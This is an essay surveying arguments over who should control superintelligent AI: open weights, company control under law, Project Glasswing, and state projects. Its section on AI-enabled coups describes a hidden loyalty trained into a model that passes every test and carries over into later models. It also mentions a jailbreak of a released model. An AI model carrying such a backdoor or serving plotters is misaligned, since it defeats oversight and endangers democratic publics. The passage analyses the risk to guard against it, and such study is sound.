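Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, wants to be more selective about which technologies spread. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) describes "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that make defense easier than attack, without giving more power to central authorities. He thinks the two aims belong together because free and decentralized societies do well when defense is easy, and he expects that easy attack would lead to conflict until the strongest party rules.

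His example is a new virus in 2042. A day after scientists identify its sequence, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Within weeks, clinics anywhere can make a vaccine from open instructions. Meanwhile, air filters slow the spread, and 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive. That is enough to bring the average number of new infections per case below one, and the outbreak dies out.

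Someone who followed this approach would publish the air tester and the vaccine instructions, but would have no reason to publish a model that helps people design the virus. Buterin criticizes those who want to decentralize and accelerate everything. They might avoid a dictatorship at first, he writes, but wherever attack is easier than defense, they would face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a self-appointed protector taking over permanently. He also thinks they have no good answer to AI disempowering humanity as a whole. He is just as wary of centralized protection, because the central authority can be the source of the danger. For example, he notes that government-funded research may have started the Covid pandemic.

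The distinction is easier to apply to an air tester than to a general AI model, because a developer can't release the model's ability to repair software without also releasing its other abilities.

Buterin was most impressed by the objection that there won't be time to build all these defenses if superintelligence is only about six years away, as some of his critics in AI safety thought likely. Somebody would therefore also have to slow the dangerous work. He suggests starting with legal liability. Users would be liable because they decide what an AI does, and deployers and developers would be liable because many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe. He would also consider making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to cause catastrophic harm, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

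If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if three major international bodies all signed a permission every week. The same signatures would cover all of these chips, so no government could exempt its army. Consumer devices would be outside the scheme.

Buterin criticizes centralization, but his proposal would give three bodies a lot of central power. All three would have to sign, so any one of them could stop most of the world's AI by refusing. They could only stop AI, though, and a body that refused would gain no AI of its own. Buterin calls liability and the pause temporary measures, since what runs on a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop five years later. The defenses would still have to be ready by then.

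Buterin (2026) applied the same distrust to private labs in *Contra Scott on SURA*, a November reply to the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander wants to keep open a "plan C", in which safety-minded companies race ahead, pause together when AI becomes really dangerous, make it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin, who claims only medium confidence, thinks people should follow rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them. He thinks plan C fails that test because rival groups can all believe they are the good ones. Alexander's side can reply that the careless companies will keep going whatever rule the careful ones adopt.

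Buterin's alternative includes splitting a model's weights between jurisdictions so that no single organization has them all, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). This would share control without letting the public download the model. He also sympathizes with open-weight labs in China and elsewhere. One reason, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), is that national plans for sharing AI's wealth would leave most people abroad without a legally binding claim to it.

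### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also favor stronger defenses, but in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and expect it to take decades to transform the economy, because organizations are slow to adopt new technology. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic measures.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues against nonproliferation, which means limiting who can get powerful models, for instance through licenses or a ban on open weights. The paper predicts that this will fail because knowledge of how to build the models is widespread and the cost keeps falling. It argues that nonproliferation would also leave society brittle, because a few companies would hold the models and one leak could defeat a policy everyone had relied on. The paper instead recommends resilience, the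 capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In practice, this often means putting defenses where attacks arrive. There is no way to tell from a request for a persuasive email whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but a mail filter can catch the fraud whichever model wrote it.

The main difficulty is that defenders may adopt AI more slowly than attackers. A water utility may take years to install better defenses, while a criminal gang can use a new model on the day it appears, so slow adoption could hurt their case. Their essay was written before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, although they were forecasting how fast organizations would adopt AI rather than how soon it would solve hard problems. Relying on resilience also assumes that society can recover from the first serious attack.

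Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. A reader of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, guessed that people who expect rapid progress would reply that mishandling a normal technology is probably better than mishandling superintelligence. That reply is persuasive if the measures are temporary, but much less so if they create a monopoly that outlasts the danger, as Barak fears.

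### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine are worried about a world in which AI does what its owners want. The title of their 2025 essay series, The Intelligence Curse, refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their people because the government's income comes out of the ground. A similar argument appears in *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Together, they describe a mechanism that goes roughly like this:

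1. States and firms now need people to work, pay taxes and fight. Even selfish rulers therefore have a reason to provide schools and hospitals.
2. AI learns to do most jobs more cheaply. Firms stop hiring junior staff and then replace more senior people.
3. Income moves from workers to the owners of AI and compute. Capital can now replace labor, and far fewer people own much capital than can work.
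4. Governments come to rely on revenue from AI companies, as oil states rely on their wells. Educating the population no longer pays for itself.
5. People lose their leverage. A strike doesn't hurt an employer who needs no workers. Rulers used to depend on soldiers who could refuse an order and officials who could delay one, but AI agents could be far more loyal.
6. People's welfare then depends on the goodwill of those who no longer need them.

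Drago and Laine therefore oppose putting AI under a single national project, even for the sake of safety. Such a project would control both technological progress and the means of production. They would rather protect society against AI disasters without centralizing power, spread AI that makes workers more useful, and strengthen democratic institutions.

The move from step 4 to step 6 is not inevitable. Norway has a large oil income and serves its citizens well, probably because it was a stable democracy before it found the oil. Voters could likewise secure a share of the income from AI while they still have leverage. Step 2 may also happen only in part, leaving enough work that only people can do, or that customers want people to do.

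Even if every step is right, broad access may not be the remedy. A worker with one AI agent has little to offer an employer who can rent a thousand. Access helps people who can combine AI with something scarce of their own, such as a skill or a customer's trust. Everyone else would need a share of the profits, or a vote that still counts.

### What each argument supports

Only some of these arguments require open weights. Some would also weaken more than others if AI proved much more dangerous, for instance if it could give ordinary users real help with a biological weapon.

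| Argument | What it supports | If AI proved much more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty in emergencies | Several independent providers, which could be closed services; open weights would reduce dependence on them | The warning about monopolies would hold, but publishing weights would be harder to justify |
| Inspection and customer control | Open weights; competing services would provide some of the competition | The safety case would fail unless defenders gained more than attackers |
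| Defensive acceleration | Open defensive tools, and open weights where they mainly help defenders | It would survive, with a pause to gain time |
| Resilience | Better defenses, and no ban on open weights | The defenses would still be useful, but could no longer replace limits on access |
| The intelligence curse | Shared income and political power, with access as a partial help | It would matter more if AI obeyed its owners, and less if nobody could control it |

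Closed models might become dangerous before open ones do. Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the best closed models have been about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years. If companies learned to align their own models while open ones remained dangerous, they would have about six months to warn everyone and prepare. That may be enough time to repair a lot of software, but very little to put air filters in the world's buildings. Alexander still doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long term.

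## The case for control by private companies under law

Another option is for the companies that build superintelligence to keep control of it while the government regulates them through safety laws. The United States does not yet have many such laws. A few states require developers to disclose their safety procedures, but federal testing is still voluntary.

Dario Amodei has set out this position most fully, in two essays. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) describes what could go wrong with powerful AI, including what companies like his own might do with it. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) discusses legislation.

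### Why leave it with the companies?

Developers usually learn what a new model can do before anyone else, while officials who write rules in advance have to guess. Amodei says that even Anthropic has guessed badly in writing its own rules. He writes that a company that sets safety requirements for its future models in advance may put 95% of its compliance effort into items that hardly matter and miss some of the largest risks. For that reason, he asked only for transparency laws until this year.

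A company that knows its system well may still judge it unfairly, especially when a lot of money depends on the release. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that in October the evaluator METR questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk report, although METR agreed that the risk was low. So developers' knowledge of their systems is a reason to let them run the tests, provided that somebody else can check their work.

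Competition is supposed to provide a further check. Customers who dislike one company's rules can switch to another, and rivals have good reason to publicize a company's flaws. If one firm turned its AI against the public, the others would have AI to resist it. Amodei thinks defenses against hostile AI will work only if the defenders have comparably powerful AI, which is a reason to want more than one developer. But he also says this check could fail, because recursive self-improvement might let the leader pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up. The leading firms are only months apart now, but the gap may widen once AI does most of the research.

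The most persuasive argument for private control is that a government already has an army, a police force and courts. It can stop a company that abuses its AI, but nobody is in a good position to stop a government that also runs the strongest AI. Amodei points out that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Automated weapons might remove that check. A private developer can also refuse government demands. Anthropic, for example, is fighting the White House in court over a demand that it drop some restrictions on military use of its models, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). But a company that can resist improper demands may also be able to resist legitimate ones.

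Amodei ranks AI companies fourth among the actors he fears, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centers. He admits this is awkward for the head of an AI company to say. Companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, he reasons, so much of what they would have to do to seize power would be illegal or at least look suspicious. But they have the data centers, the best experts and daily contact with up to hundreds of millions of users, whom they could manipulate.

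In the June essay, Amodei cites the East India Company as an example of a firm that took on the powers of a state. The example isn't reassuring for anyone who wants to rely on regulation, because Parliament began to regulate the company's rule in India in 1773 but didn't end it until 1858.

### Amodei's proposal: an aviation regulator for AI

Amodei compares frontier models to airplanes, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if someone designs or operates them badly. He wants a regulator along the lines of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. It would work roughly like this:

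- Every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute would go through mandatory tests by a qualified third party, either a government agency or a private evaluator that the government authorizes and inspects.
- The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse.
- The government could block or reverse a release if the results showed an unacceptable risk. It could use this power only for those four dangers, and the law would include protections against political favoritism.
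- Developers would have to guard their weights, test their own security regularly and promptly report serious incidents.

Amodei says stricter rules may be needed, perhaps quite soon, if the strongest systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes. He doesn't want to legislate for that yet, because he thinks rules written too early tend not to solve the problem they were meant to solve.

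A more immediate problem with the airplane comparison is that a superintelligent model could be useful to its owner, or dangerous to everyone else, from the day it finished training. An airplane can't do much harm until it leaves the ground, so it makes sense to inspect it before it carries passengers. A power to block releases wouldn't stop a company from keeping the model and using it to outcompete its customers or influence an election. Amodei's tests for loss of control and automated research are relevant to internal use, but the penalty he describes is still a ban on deployment.

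In the January essay, Amodei suggests that companies could publicly commit not to build or stockpile military hardware privately, not to let single individuals use large amounts of compute without accountability, and not to use their products for propaganda. These commitments address the right danger, but he presents them as voluntary. A legislature could make all of them law, which would strengthen the case for company control.

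Amodei would also limit what the government can do with AI. He wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. He would guarantee anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, access to AI at least as capable as any the government uses against them. This resembles Zuckerberg's idea of giving everyone a superintelligent lawyer, but Amodei would make access a legal right and specify how capable the AI has to be.

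### What OpenAI says about sharing the benefits

OpenAI has put more emphasis on spreading the benefits. Its 2018 charter commits it to use its influence over the most advanced AI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that unduly concentrate power. In a June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman wrote that developers should first solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. Zuckerberg's goal is similar, but the main difference is the order, since he expects wide use to help bring about alignment.

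Some AI companies also plan to share their profits with the public. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation received about a quarter of the company's shares and announced that it would spend $25 billion, initially on health and on protecting society against AI risks. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei points to a similar step by Anthropic, which recently contributed 5% in stock to a public benefit fund.

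These plans could do a lot of good, but they share use and profits, not control. A company that makes its service cheap can raise the price later. A foundation's shares are harder to take back, but the public doesn't choose who decides how to spend the money.

### Project Glasswing

The main test of company control so far began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced a model that it didn't plan to sell to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, which is known for its security.

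Anthropic expected others to build models similar to Mythos Preview soon and wanted defenders to have a head start. It gave the model to 11 named partners, including Amazon's cloud unit, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

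Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 22, 2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Repairs were much slower. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, so more fixes were on the way, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because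 they couldn't keep up.

On June 2 Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Anthropic also wrote that no developer it knew of, itself included, had safeguards robust enough for a general release.

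One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, relying on its new classifiers. Three days after that, Amazon told senior White House officials about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, according to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). The government issued its order against both models the same day. Anthropic may well have finished its safeguards in the week before the release, but it alone decided they were good enough, and no law required anyone else to agree. That another company reported the jailbreak is some evidence that firms do check one another.

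### Who objected to Glasswing

At the end of April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organizations access to Mythos, citing security and a shortage of compute, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that compute was not a constraint and that it was discussing new partners with the government, as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported. The larger expansion in June came after several weeks of those talks.

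Most other critics thought the group was too small, or that Anthropic shouldn't have chosen its members. Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, objected that the company had turned to a handpicked group, and wanted workers and watchdogs to be included too. Two of the partners, Amazon and Google, are also large investors in Anthropic.

*Glasswing exposed a governance gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the most detailed objection, which is that Anthropic decided who could use a powerful offensive tool and who could prepare for it, without agreed criteria and without answering to anyone. People would apply even a simple-sounding rule like "credible defenders first" differently. An American company will think of the firms whose software Americans use, while people in a smaller country may think of their own government's cybersecurity agency.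 If two factions claim to be the legitimate government, giving the model to one means taking sides, and refusing both may also help the stronger one. A related post, *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, accepts Glasswing as a useful precedent but warns that it left a few private actors to make decisions about threats to whole states.

The European Union's experience supports this objection. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the EU negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June, then lost that access within days because of the US order. Its 27 member countries had to ask a company for the means to examine their own defenses, and then wait for the US government.

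The Stimson Center commentary argues that limits on access gain little time, because open models are only six to nine months behind, and that governments should focus on repairing systems instead. It accepts, though, that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind. That seems correct, because the flaws were real, defenders needed time, and no public body was ready to choose the defenders.

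Anthropic has responded to some of this criticism. At the launch, it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such projects. Since October 6, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models, although Anthropic still judges the applications.

Glasswing was also an easy case because nearly everyone wants browsers and power grids to be secure, which made it clear who the defenders were. If a model were exceptionally good at persuasion or military planning, the "defenders" a company chose would be its political allies.

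### Who can overrule the chief executive?

Amodei doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, is adequate for companies this powerful. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each added to it.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance profit against a public mission. The independent Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board, and it kept that power when the company went public in November, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). The trustees don't run the company, but the directors they choose could overrule or dismiss Amodei. Both safeguards have weaknesses. The public can't sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its mission, because Delaware law gives that right only to shareholders. Anthropic also wrote in 2023 that a large enough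 supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has appointed the company's directors since the 2025 restructuring and can remove them. The foundation's safety committee can also halt a release. Formally, this is the strongest of the three arrangements, but at the time of the restructuring almost the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards.

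OpenAI is also the only one of the three whose board has tried to remove its chief executive. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him then left the board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they couldn't make the employees accept it. Employees could use the same power to stop a reckless chief executive, although they would be risking shares that may be worth a fortune. They would lose that power if AI took over most of their work.

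Meta's board now reviews releases for safety, but Zuckerberg could replace the directors because his shares carry ten votes each and give him a majority of the shareholder vote. The board could delay him, but in practice only a government or a court can overrule him for long.

### Rules that a company can change

AI companies are unelected and can rewrite their own rules. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections. According to Exame, the company could have had to stop even if its competitors carried on. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in the third version of the policy, published in February 2026. Other developers have also retreated from earlier pledges, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral, a French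 developer of open-weight models, told Axios that it was a risk in itself for a handful of companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone.

Users may not know the rules. When Fable 5 came out, it silently switched to a weaker model for requests that looked like distillation. Researchers protested, and Anthropic apologized and made the switch visible two days later, according to the Stimson Center. Public pressure worked only because people knew about the practice.

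The harshest criticism came on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In the "MisAnthropic Statement", scientists, lawyers and technologists wrote that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accused it of a reckless attempt to amass power. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized the statement. The signatories included the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed.

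Critics made three main charges against Anthropic. The first is that it is racing to be the first to achieve recursive self-improvement while warning that this could concentrate power and escape human control. In its filing for the share sale, the company described a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps to build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The second charge is that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, and the third is that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, which Mint places in California and New York.

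The first two charges are largely documented. The third is compatible with Amodei's claim that Anthropic helped pass California's and New York's transparency laws, since a company can ask for a weaker bill and then support it. Exame observed that the statement is about the company's conduct and isn't a technical test of its models. Some signatories also have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded a rival developer, xAI, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

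Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National, but Amodei had answered similar criticism in October from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose grievances included the dropped commitment and the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei listed decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic, such as delaying Mythos, filtering biology requests aggressively, refusing to sell to companies based in China and standing up to the Pentagon. Mowshowitz agrees that the disadvantages were substantial, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of the decisions.

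In the June essay, Amodei offers a more general defense, that companies can adapt voluntary rules as they learn, which is much harder with legislation. This is true, and some of Anthropic's early rules probably deserved to go. But a promise to pause even if competitors don't matters only when pausing would hurt the company. If the company can drop the promise then, outsiders can't rely on it, however sincerely it was made.

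Under this position, private companies would control superintelligent AI within limits set by law. In *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves" and noted that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Experts and former government evaluators told the AP that the companies also seemed to be trying to set the terms of their own oversight.

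A draft bill that Anthropic gave to a few congressional offices, and that leaked in September, gives that suspicion some support. In June Amodei had written that the government should have the power to block a dangerous model, but under the draft the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block it, with an independent evaluator's assessment as evidence. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the draft was a partial translation of the company's ideas and that the company would revise the section on state law, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Calvin wrote that the bill seemed to set an extremely high bar for the government to block a company's systems. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than no bill, given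 how much state law it would override.

A good reason to involve a court is that a judge can protect a company from an official with a grudge, and Anthropic has cause to want that after the shutdown of Fable 5. But a court case takes time, and the company would know far more about the model than the government's lawyers did. It could also use the model to argue its side. Amodei wants citizens to have AI as capable as whatever the government uses against them. In a case about superintelligence, the government would likewise need AI as capable as whatever the company uses against it.

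## The case for government control

A government that has to take AI companies to court may always be a step behind, because the companies have both the strongest systems and the people who understand them. Some people therefore want the state to do more than regulate. How much more varies a lot, and someone who supports a mild form of government control may have good reasons to oppose a strong one. The main forms, roughly from weakest to strongest, are:

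- Testing before release: officials examine a model, but the developer decides what to do about the results.
- Licensing: a developer needs permission to release a model, or even to train it.
- Power over access: the government decides who may use a model, for instance the army but not the public, or citizens but not foreigners.
- Part ownership: the state holds shares, which bring in income and may carry votes.
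- A single state project: the government builds the strongest AI, itself or through contractors, and nobody else in the country may compete.

The aviation-style regulator Amodei proposes would combine testing with licensing, so both are compatible with company control. The main disagreement is about the other three. The ranking is rough, because a state that owned half of a company but had no say in its decisions would have less control than a state that could block a release.

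### Superintelligence as a weapon

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a state project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, according to the chapter summaries in BMann Consulting's *Article*. Democracies don't leave such weapons to private companies, and Aschenbrenner compares doing so with superintelligence to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. Companies help to build nuclear warheads, but the president decides whether to use them. Voters can replace the president, but they didn't elect Sam Altman of OpenAI or Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

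Aschenbrenner also argues that private labs can't protect superintelligence from rival states. *AGI as National Security*, a set of notes on the essay, explains that a rival could steal the models' weights or the algorithmic secrets, the research breakthroughs behind the models. Aschenbrenner thinks those secrets could help a rival as much as having 10 to 100 times the compute. He puts the labs' security at the level of a "random startup". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, asserting that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. Companies can improve their security, but only a state can run a counterintelligence service or threaten to retaliate.

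Aschenbrenner writes that he "would almost never advocate for heavy government involvement" in industry. Dubach points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that three pages later he calls for what would be the largest peacetime nationalization in American history. The notes describe the plan more mildly, as a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed, in which the labs "voluntarily" merge into a national effort. The difference would matter a great deal to shareholders but less to everyone else, because the state would decide how to use the system in both versions.

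The argument about authority is strong for weapons, but a superintelligence would also practise medicine, do research and make up a large part of the workforce. A state with sole control of it would have power over far more than war. Supporters can reply that civilian uses would come later, as nuclear power came after the bomb. The argument about security is weaker than it looks, because the Manhattan Project leaked. Klaus Fuchs, one of its physicists, spied for the Soviet Union, whose first bomb closely copied an American design.

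A state project wouldn't solve alignment either. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) analyzes a scenario where the US government develops the strongest AI under its direct control and proposes seven safety features to reduce the risks. Officials would have to choose to adopt them, and they might be as rushed as any company.

### Sanders and public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders wants public ownership for different reasons. In June 2026 he argued that AI was built on "our collective human intelligence", including books, songs, code and scientific research (The Washington Times, 2026). He concluded that the public should share in the profits and help decide what happens next. His office announced the bill on June 18 in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, and complained that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" were deciding the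 technology's future with no democratic input.

Under the bill, the largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50%, in stock, into a fund overseen by an independent commission. Sanders estimates that the fund would hold nearly $7 trillion, according to Newsday. That is about $20,000 per American. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each person would get roughly $800 annually, which would help but not replace a salary. The payments could grow a lot if AI took over most work, since the companies would then be worth far more.

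The idea has had a warmer reception than one might expect. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported that Altman sought a private meeting with Sanders just after the announcement. Trump spoke of giving "pieces" of the companies to the American public. According to Ma (2026), Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks opposed government stakes but admitted that Sanders's proposal appealed even to conservatives.

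Owning shares may not give the government control, though. In *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill Designed to Create Greater Public Ownership*, Boulard (2026) reported that the security expert Bruce Schneier said "control will be maintained by the tech oligarchs" under the bill, and the government would gain only a conflict of interest in regulating them. The conflict is real, because a safety rule that cut the companies' value by a tenth would cost the fund about $700 billion. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue instead for taxing the energy that AI companies use and having governments develop public AI as an alternative to private AI.

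Sanders and Aschenbrenner would both put the government in charge of something that companies now own, but carrying out one plan could still disappoint the other's supporters. A secret military project could keep the weights from China without giving the public anything, and the labs' security could remain as poor as before even if a public fund paid every citizen a dividend.

### One Western project or several?

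*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organization Forethought, examines the strongest form of government control. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks, a step short of superintelligence. The paper compares one centralized project with several competing ones in terms of racing, security and the concentration of power.

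A single project would have no Western competitors to race against. But the government could slow a race between companies by regulating them. Competition also sometimes makes companies safer, for example when they expose flaws in each other's systems. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western compute might increase the American lead and leave time to slow down later. But it might also prompt China to centralize its own effort, or the project's bureaucracy might cancel out the gain. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it harder to pause when a pause mattered most.

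A single government project would have fewer systems to secure and could use the government's best protection, but it would also be a much more attractive target. Forethought suspects that centralization would do more to keep the model weights from terrorists and small states than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have more reason to try. The government could also improve security without centralizing development, by protecting several companies or requiring them to protect themselves.

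Forethought is most confident in its argument about power. A single project would have more power than any one company has now, and no rival would have the expertise to notice if something was wrong. The project would also have little reason to sell its best systems to the public, because no competitor would force it to. Its designers could include safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so a powerful enough project could drop them.

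Forethought's best guess is that centralization would do more harm than good, although it calls the question very unclear. This judgment depends heavily on its estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who put the chance at 50% might accept a greater risk of dictatorship for a better chance to slow down, provided that a single project would actually do so.

The analysis also describes some useful arrangements between the two extremes. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with several companies. Alternatively, the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The government could also require the leading company to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one,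 which would limit how far it could pull ahead. All of these arrangements give the state considerable power without making it the only owner.

### How a coup could succeed without soldiers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied the worst way in which concentrated power could go wrong in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Forethought also published. They argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. The steps are:

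1. Today, anyone who seizes power needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse.
2. AI systems replace soldiers, police officers and officials. The reasons may be ordinary ones, such as cost, speed and fear of falling behind other countries.
3. Somebody secures the loyalty of these systems. A head of state might do it openly, by having them built to obey the person at the top. Someone at the developer might do it secretly, by training a hidden loyalty into a model that behaves normally in every test.
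4. Once AI does most AI research, a hidden loyalty can pass from one generation of models to the next, including models that an army later buys.
5. The group keeps the strongest models for itself and uses them for planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design. It has the equivalent of a huge staff, none of whom will talk to a journalist.
6. The group acts. People still object, but they no longer hold the jobs in which a refusal could stop it.

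Soldiers have stopped coups by refusing orders that machines trained to obey the plotters would carry out. In August 1991, hard-liners in Moscow tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempt collapsed within three days.

The plotters wouldn't need a whole army, so the risk matters even though no country will replace its whole army soon. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces didn't intervene. The technical steps are more uncertain, because nobody knows how reliably a person could hide a loyalty in a model or whether it would survive several generations of retraining. The plotters would also be trusting their lives to systems that might be misaligned with them.

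A single state project would make several of these steps easier, since the same few people could control the army, the strongest AI and the experts able to inspect it. But the mechanism works for a company as well. A chief executive could plant a hidden loyalty in systems that the company sold to the armed forces, or keep its best model back and use it to gain influence over the government. So the danger is exclusive control, whoever has it, and the remedies that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose apply to both:

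- Developers should write and enforce rules that stop their AI from helping anyone seize power. In a government, the rules would have to bind the president. In a company, they would have to bind the chief executive and any employee who can use a version without safeguards.
- Independent experts should audit models for hidden loyalties, which would mean examining how the developer trained them as well as how they behave. This is most urgent before a company supplies an army.
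- Several parties should have access to the strongest capabilities. A state project could share them with the legislature and the courts, while a company could share them with public overseers and outside researchers.
- Governments should set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no one developer could take control of all of them.

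AI capabilities can be shared without being given to everybody. A parliament with its own frontier model would check a president even if the public had a weaker one. Somebody would still have to enforce rules like this before power shifts, and the people best placed to do that are often the ones the rules would restrain.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government has already fought with an AI company over whether its model should refuse some orders. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier company to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarizes a court petition in which Anthropic says it then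 agreed to drop all its restrictions except the bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

On February 27, 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. In early March, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Chatham House reported that no American company had received that label before. The Pentagon had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, and contractors could no longer use the products in work for the department.

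The government had a reasonable concern. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told an appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). An elected government shouldn't have to discover during a war that a supplier has changed its mind. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the Pentagon could stop buying from a company it didn't trust. That seems right, and it would have harmed Anthropic far less than a label meant for security threats.

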